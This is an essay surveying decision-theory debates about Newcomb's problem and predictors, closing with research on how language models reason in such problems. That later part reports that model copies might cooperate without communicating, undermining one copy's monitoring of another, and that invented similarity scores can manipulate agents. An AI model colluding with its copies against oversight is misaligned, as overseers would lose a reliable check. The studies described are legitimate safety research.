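Every theory favours Up after heads. After tails, the values of Up and Down depend on what the demon predicted. If it expected Up after both results, it learns nothing from Up and is surprised by Down, so it guesses at random either way. Up is then worth 34 and Down 22. If it expected Down after tails, it treats Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down 44.

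An evidential decision maker compares 34 with 44 and announces Down after tails. Her announcements reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's rule compares 34 + 40 with 22 + 44 and announces Up. The demon then has to guess at random after both results, and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Some other causal theorists use the evidential values when neither act dominates, and they would do no better than the evidential decision maker.

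The evidential decision maker does well after tails, where 44 is the most anyone can get. She loses after heads, because her plan for tails has removed her chance of 400. Weatherson points out that if we replace the 400 with anything below 60, evidential decision makers have the higher average, although the choice after tails is the same. He concludes that average wealth measures which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Evidential theorists judge a choice by what can still happen, so they cannot consistently use this measure against their rivals. Someone who chooses policies can use it, because she picks the plan with the higher average whatever the top prize is.

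Ian Wells had earlier devised a two-stage case in which evidential decision makers pay to restrict their own later choice. Ahmed objected that agents who expect to choose differently later have different evidence now, so comparing them is unfair. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about the opaque box, so Ahmed's objection would undermine the original argument for taking one box. In the coin game, by contrast, all choosers have the same beliefs once the coin lands tails.

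### A loss for every rule

No theory can win all such comparisons. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct, for any decision rule, a problem that defeats it. The agent must take one of two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 or an opaque one. The agent knows that whoever prepared the boxes first worked out what the rule permits in this situation, and put $2,000 in the opaque box only if the rule forbids taking it.

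If the rule permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, and followers who take it do worse than someone who always takes the transparent one. Adding an exception for this problem creates a new rule, and someone can prepare new boxes against it.

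Here it is enough to compute what the rule permits, without predicting the particular agent. Everyone faces identical boxes, so a losing agent cannot say that others had better opportunities. If we subtract $1,500 from every payoff, followers of the rule in the first case lose $500 while others gain $500. This assumes that the agent has to play. If she can walk away without losing anything, a rule of refusing every offer protects her from exploitation, but she also misses every bargain.

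The argument is limited because causal and evidential theory give no consistent answer for an agent who can work out what her own theory permits. Such an agent also knows what is in the opaque box. If her theory forbade taking that box, she would know it held $2,000, and the theory would then require her to take it. If her theory permitted taking it, she would know it was empty, and the theory would then forbid taking it.

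Lewis found a related limit when he imagined a predictor who announces a million-dollar reward for whichever choice is irrational by evidential theory. If the contestant believes the predictor, that choice becomes very good news and therefore rational by evidential standards, so the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the outcome a "standoff" and regretted it, because he had hoped to show that a predictor could openly reward irrationality on anyone's view of rationality.

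Skalse considers the reply that a rule can be right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. A theory that evaluates its own advice this way has a consistent answer, but its followers take $1,000 knowing that the other box contains $2,000.

### Which problems are fair

Anyone who claims that no rival theory does better must therefore state which class of problems counts as fair. Theorists have proposed several such classes, and which theory does best depends largely on the class chosen.

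| Condition for a fair comparison | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on the act, with the same boxes for everyone | Excluded | Excluded | Causal |
| Agents have the same options, evidence and desires | Included | Excluded | Evidential |
| Payoffs depend only on the agent's policy | Included | Included | Functional and other policy theories |
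| Payoffs do not depend on which theory the agent follows | Included | Included | Perhaps none |

Under the first condition, Newcomb's problem shows only that two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who face the same boxes. Ahmed uses the second condition. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it fair for a predictor to reward an agent for a predicted act but unfair to reward the procedure behind it, for example by paying only people who choose options alphabetically. The third condition suits functional decision theory because, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it, an agent using that theory chooses the best decision rule to follow rather than the best act.

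Skalse's boxes satisfy all these conditions except possibly the second. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which two agents can face the same problem: their surroundings work the same way, they make the same observations, or they assign the same probabilities to everything. Agents who follow the targeted rule face the same problem as those who don't in the first two senses. If the agents know which rule they follow, their problems differ in the third sense, because each can infer something different from the prospect of taking the opaque box. Requiring the same probabilities would exclude Skalse's boxes, but it would also exclude Newcomb's problem whenever the contestants know their own theories.

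A different response is to test each theory against boxes prepared for that theory, so that each has its own problem and none gains an advantage. This works only if we can say which problem for one theory corresponds to a given problem for another. The counterpart to Newcomb's problem would be a set-up that makes one-boxers poor, and *Poor one-boxers* notes how difficult it is to construct one.

### Testing theories like medicines

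In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes comparing decision theories by their effects, as a pharmacist compares drugs, instead of deriving them from axioms. The comparisons use thought experiments in which the agent's probabilities match the real chances, she can calculate without limit, and the payoffs do not refer to the theory she uses. We then vary one thing and work out what difference it makes.

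In Newcomb's problem, which choice does better depends on whether we vary the act or the theory. If we vary only the act, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. If we vary the theory, starting from a time when adopting it can still affect the forecast, people whose theory favours taking one box get about $1 million. Greene prefers to vary the theory, arguing that it would be odd if being rational left someone worse off than others with equal abilities, beliefs and luck. Varying the theory also favours taking one box when both boxes are transparent, and smoking in the lesion problem, since adopting another theory does not remove a lesion. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives all three answers.

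Greene finds that the existing alternatives do not pass either. Edward McClennen's theory requires agents to carry out earlier resolutions, which does not help someone who first hears of the predictor after the forecast. Christopher Meacham's requires them to follow the plan they would have chosen before having any evidence. To evaluate that plan causally, they need a probability that the forecast has not happened yet, which is hard to assign without evidence. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test, and Skalse's argument supports this.

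A causal theorist can accept the results of these experiments. They show which theory to teach someone before the forecast, and causal theorists already agree that it can be rational to make oneself a one-boxer at that stage.

In June 2026, Sjölander gave this kind of test a mathematical form. A policy-maker can change which theory a population uses, perhaps through education. A theory d's performance is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone used d. Besides evidential and causal theory, Sjölander considers a new proposal called personal decision theory. On Sjölander's definitions, causal agents choose the act with the best average effect across the population, while personal agents choose the act they expect to be best for themselves.

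For the main results, Sjölander assumes that people have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Sjölander proves from these assumptions that causal theory does at least as well as evidential theory, and that personal theory does at least as well as any theory. For example, suppose 60% of people get a utility of 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the rest get the reverse. Causal agents all smoke and average 0.6, while personal agents each do what suits them and average 1.

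The optimality result is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent with a correct personal model knows exactly what would result from each act. Nobody can do better than an agent who knows this and picks the best act.

In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect an agent's theory, since the theory then affects how much money is in the box. Let Δ be the amount by which switching people from evidential to causal theory would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box, causal theory performs better when

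Δ < x/z,

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With the usual prizes, evidential theory performs better as soon as Δ exceeds a tenth of a percentage point. Sjölander also assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act, so personal theory performs exactly as well as causal theory.

### How the forecast is made

Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor who looks only at age and education may do much better than chance, but the forecasts would stay the same if everyone adopted a new decision theory. In that case Δ is zero, and two-boxers do better by Sjölander's measure.

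Neal reaches a similar verdict in August 2026 by asking how a predictor could work in practice. One feasible method is to sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and look up how people in each category have chosen before. This can be accurate enough for evidential and causal decision theory to conflict. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational against such a predictor, and hopes this will seem like common sense once the mechanism is clear. An evidential theorist can reply that the mechanism makes no difference if the conditional probabilities are the same.

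But those probabilities can differ from the predictor's record. Neal imagines contestants who choose using a random device. Half take one box with probability 80%, and the other half with probability 20%. A predictor who can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the device's result is right 80% of the time. A contestant who has settled on 80% can infer that the predictor expected one box, so the opaque box is full whatever the device selects.

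Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor must simulate the contestant, and that even causal decision theory then favours taking one box. This verdict depends on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a simulated contestant would be conscious and unable to tell that she was not the real one. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, choosing at random may be best. Neal concludes that causal decision theory is right in every version. Greene's test also favours one box when forecasts are nearly perfect, but because the contestant's decision theory influences the forecast.

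### Expected loss, sure loss and regret

Whether a loss is a good objection to a decision theory also depends on the kind of loss. An expected loss depends on which probabilities we use. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer expects a profit just before he pays and a loss just afterwards. His loss is a better objection than the two-boxer's low average winnings, because he soon agrees that he made a bad purchase, while the two-boxer remains glad of the extra $1,000.

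A sure loss does not depend on probabilities, but it counts against a theory only if the agent could have done better. The man in Death in Damascus will die whichever city he chooses. In Spencer's version of Newcomb-Insurance, by contrast, the causal decision maker accepts a sure loss when another pair of choices would have guaranteed a gain. Even then, the loss shows only that the agent's choices fit together badly, and it takes a further argument to show which one was wrong. For example, the buyer who pays to cancel the Adversarial Offer is sensibly protecting himself from his own later purchase.

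Regret is the weakest objection, because it need not involve any loss and no theory can exclude it. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves that regret can't be excluded, using an example in which an agent chooses among n boxes. An observer assigns a probability to the agent choosing each box, and at least one of these probabilities must be 1/n or lower. The observer is sure that a predictor knows the probabilities and has made the first box with such a low probability the best. With ten boxes, the observer must therefore think it at least 90% likely that the agent won't choose the best one.

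People can also regret the kind of agent they are. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a two-boxer blames the predictor for rewarding irrational dispositions and says it is too late to do anything about it. Greene objects that the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. The two-boxer can accept this and still wish she had been the kind of person the predictor expects to take one box. That gives her a reason to change before the next prediction, but a causal theorist will deny that it gives her any reason to leave the $1,000 behind now.

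## How AI agents choose when they are predicted

Philosophers usually have to stipulate that a predictor is accurate because nobody can run the same person twice from the same starting point, but software is routinely rerun this way. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a test environment that keeps its own copy of the program it is testing. It can train the copy on an invented history, such as one in which every reward so far was zero. The real program's next reward can then depend on what the copy does.

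A program may also have to deal with copies of itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes Newcomb-like problems as cases with "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world". Such cases are becoming common because many people build their agents on the same few language models, so two negotiating agents may run on the same model.

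A predictor with a copy of a language model can still forecast its choice wrongly, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Running the copy many times shows how likely each choice is, but not which one the next run will make. The choice is easy to forecast if the model nearly always gives the same answer, and gets harder to forecast as its answers become more evenly divided.

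### Knowing the theories and following them

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test competence and have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Others test a model's attitude, meaning what it would do itself when causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Models that did better on the competence questions also gave answers that agreed with evidential decision theory more often.

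Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one language model, reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. When a model reasoned more before answering, both its competence and its agreement with evidential theory increased.

The best models now make few mistakes about what the theories recommend. Oesterheld also wrote most of DTBench, a similar benchmark that, according to Epoch AI, has 407 competence questions and 130 attitude questions. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Fable 5 answered 98% of the competence questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

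It is harder to say which theory the models favour. Answers that match evidential theory might reflect functional theory instead, since both recommend taking one box and cooperating with a copy. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly considered functional theory or a close relative. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory instead, and it gave that answer 10 times. This suggests that Mythos 5 leans towards functional theory, though 12 cases is a small sample and the model itself decided what each theory implied.

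An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, shows no such clear pattern. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the dataset's team reviewed 17 attitude questions on which the model did not fully agree with evidential theory. In 13 of them, functional and evidential theory give the same answer, so the model departed from both. The commenter had already set aside some questions that also measure other things. One was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal theory could easily answer the same way.

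The closest these results come to testing exploitation is a question about XOR blackmail, in a version where an agent that trades shares fears a scandal. Mythos 5 worked out that an evidential decision maker would pay, called this "managing the news", and refused to pay. But it also recognized the puzzle, named a paper that discusses it, and wrote down which answer it thought was expected. Anthropic says that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. The refusal shows that Mythos 5 is familiar with the literature, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it were managing a real account and received a similar letter in unfamiliar words.

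Knowing what the theories recommend is also different from having preferences that satisfy their axioms. Cooper and colleagues' index includes a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. For example, one run of a model is asked for the probability of A, and another for the probability of "A and B", which should not be higher. Even the best models fall well short of full consistency. The questions are about abstract subjects, and the models may be more consistent about simple bets. Still, no trained system is known to satisfy any of the axiom systems from Savage onwards, so we cannot use their theorems to infer a model's probabilities and utilities from its choices.

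### Playing against a similar agent

Anthropic tests models on decision theory partly because those that lean towards evidential decision theory might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tests how language models respond when they learn that another player is similar to them.

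The main game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, but did not at first explain how they had measured similarity. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
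|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and becomes complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a similarity of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts throughout, with a slow rise |

A calculation helps to explain the first row. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let b be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Kundu and colleagues found that models often assume that a player who does not match them will defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so a model should cooperate if b is above 50%. In a few cases, models assumed that such a player will do the opposite of what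 they do. Defecting is then worth b + 3(1 − b), and the threshold rises to 75%.

Both calculations are evidential. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally instead, and defected even at 100% similarity. The models that cooperated do not seem to have done so out of kindness. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the players' written reasons, and the player's own payoff was prominent throughout, while the players' total welfare was mostly absent.

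The models' responses to similarity depended on more than its value as evidence. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described differences instead of similarities. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another experiment, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from a particular benchmark. The choice of benchmark made little difference, even though some benchmarks tested moral reasoning and others everyday interests. Two of the supposed benchmarks were coin tosses and die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

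Cooperating because of matching coin tosses is a mistake on evidential theory too, because the tosses are no evidence of how the other player will choose. It also makes a model easy to exploit. With the payoffs above, a player who always defects gets 1 against a model that defects, but 3 against a model that cooperates because of a made-up similarity score. This exploit relies on deception, whereas the letter-writer in XOR blackmail tells the truth, but both schemes take advantage of an agent that treats its own act as good news. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented scores to manipulate agents.

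Real scores can also mislead. When the researchers measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers to very hard academic questions, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected. When each model instead judged the similarity itself, after reading the other's answers and explanations, the scores were much higher and cooperation was common, even though the models' behaviour on the questions was the same.

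These were mostly smaller and cheaper models playing for points, so the results may not carry over to stronger models that control money. In these tests, though, someone who had already run one of the six models in the first row at 0% or 100% similarity could forecast its next choice almost perfectly.

### Learning to take both boxes

Language models learn about Newcomb's problem partly from people's writing. A program that learns only from rewards might answer differently. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to choose the acts that have earned more. A value-based learner does this by keeping an estimate of the reward for each act.

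Suppose such a program faces Newcomb's problem many times. Before each trial, the predictor reads the program's current probability p of taking one box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. It cannot foresee which act the program will then select at random. Taking one box therefore earns p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both earns $1,000 more at every value of p, so the program learns to take both. It ends up with $1,000 per trial, while a program that always took one box would earn $1,000,000.

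In 2021, James Bell and colleagues studied environments in which rewards, or what happens next, can depend directly on the agent's policy. They proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy and may never reach the best one, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the example above, always taking one box is not ratifiable, so the program cannot settle on it even though it would earn the most.

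Anthropic mentions a related argument that reinforcement learning might push language models towards causal decision theory, since many training methods favour acts that cause high reward. But what the program learns also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor could foresee the random selection on each trial, the program would find the opaque box full when it took one box and empty when it took both. Its estimates would then favour taking one box, and it would learn to act like an evidential decision maker without using any concept of evidence or causation.

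Newcomb's problem looks less paradoxical in this setting because taking one box is clearly the optimal strategy, according to *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. That is true if "optimal" means earning the highest average reward, but causal theorists do not accept average reward as the measure of a good choice.

### Planning for the worst case

If learning the value of each act leads to the wrong policy, a designer can have the agent compare whole policies instead. Infra-Bayesian agents do this. They also handle uncertainty differently from ordinary Bayesian agents, which give each hypothesis about their environment a probability and average over the hypotheses. The usual guarantees for the ordinary Bayesian method require one of the hypotheses to be true, which is implausible if the environment contains predictors as complicated as the agent.

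An infra-Bayesian agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise keeps a set of hypotheses without deciding how likely each one is. It values each policy by the average reward the policy would earn under the worst hypothesis in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

The agent also remembers what it could have earned in situations that did not arise. Suppose it would have earned $10 if a fair coin had landed heads, but the coin lands tails. A Bayesian agent drops the heads branch from its calculations, while an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the branch's contribution, 0.5 × $10 = $5, as a fixed amount. This matters because the hypothesis that is worst for the rest of the plan may not be the one that was worst for the whole plan. If the agent considered only what remained, it might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Updateless decision theory similarly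 keeps the original weight of worlds the agent now knows are not actual.

Aryal and colleagues built a small working version and tested it on problems where the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In one test, the first machine paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second between 40% and 80%. The probabilities could change at every step, perhaps chosen by an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent always used the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4 per step. It was compared with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case, some of which chose the first machine. The comparison is weak, as Aryal and colleagues partly concede, because a Bayesian who considered all the allowed probabilities equally likely would also choose the second machine.

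The next, more informative test used two machines, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the agent could also lose 1,000 by choosing the better machine. Regret here means the shortfall from what an agent with full knowledge could expect.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
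| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case helped a great deal when the Bayesian agent badly misjudged the risk, but made no difference when that agent correctly believed the world was dangerous. In a mostly safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times higher, because it kept avoiding a machine that was nearly always harmless.

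Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy at those stakes. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no rival hypotheses to guard against. It took one box because it compared policies, not because it planned for the worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential decision maker would also take one box, so on this problem the agent does better only than a causal one.

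### Testing exploitation directly

None of these experiments tests a predictor that profits from the agent it predicts. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on software. An experimenter could give a language model a small budget, run it a hundred times on the Adversarial Offer, and note which box it buys most often. She would then use that box as her forecast and make the offer for real, with the original $3 prizes and $1 price.

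A model that always declines would lose nothing. A model that buys would lose money on average if it chose its usual box in more than two-thirds of its purchases, but would profit if it split its purchases evenly between the boxes. The experimenter would also have to hide the offer inside an ordinary task to learn more than a written puzzle can show. Otherwise, the model might recognize the problem and recall what philosophers say about it.
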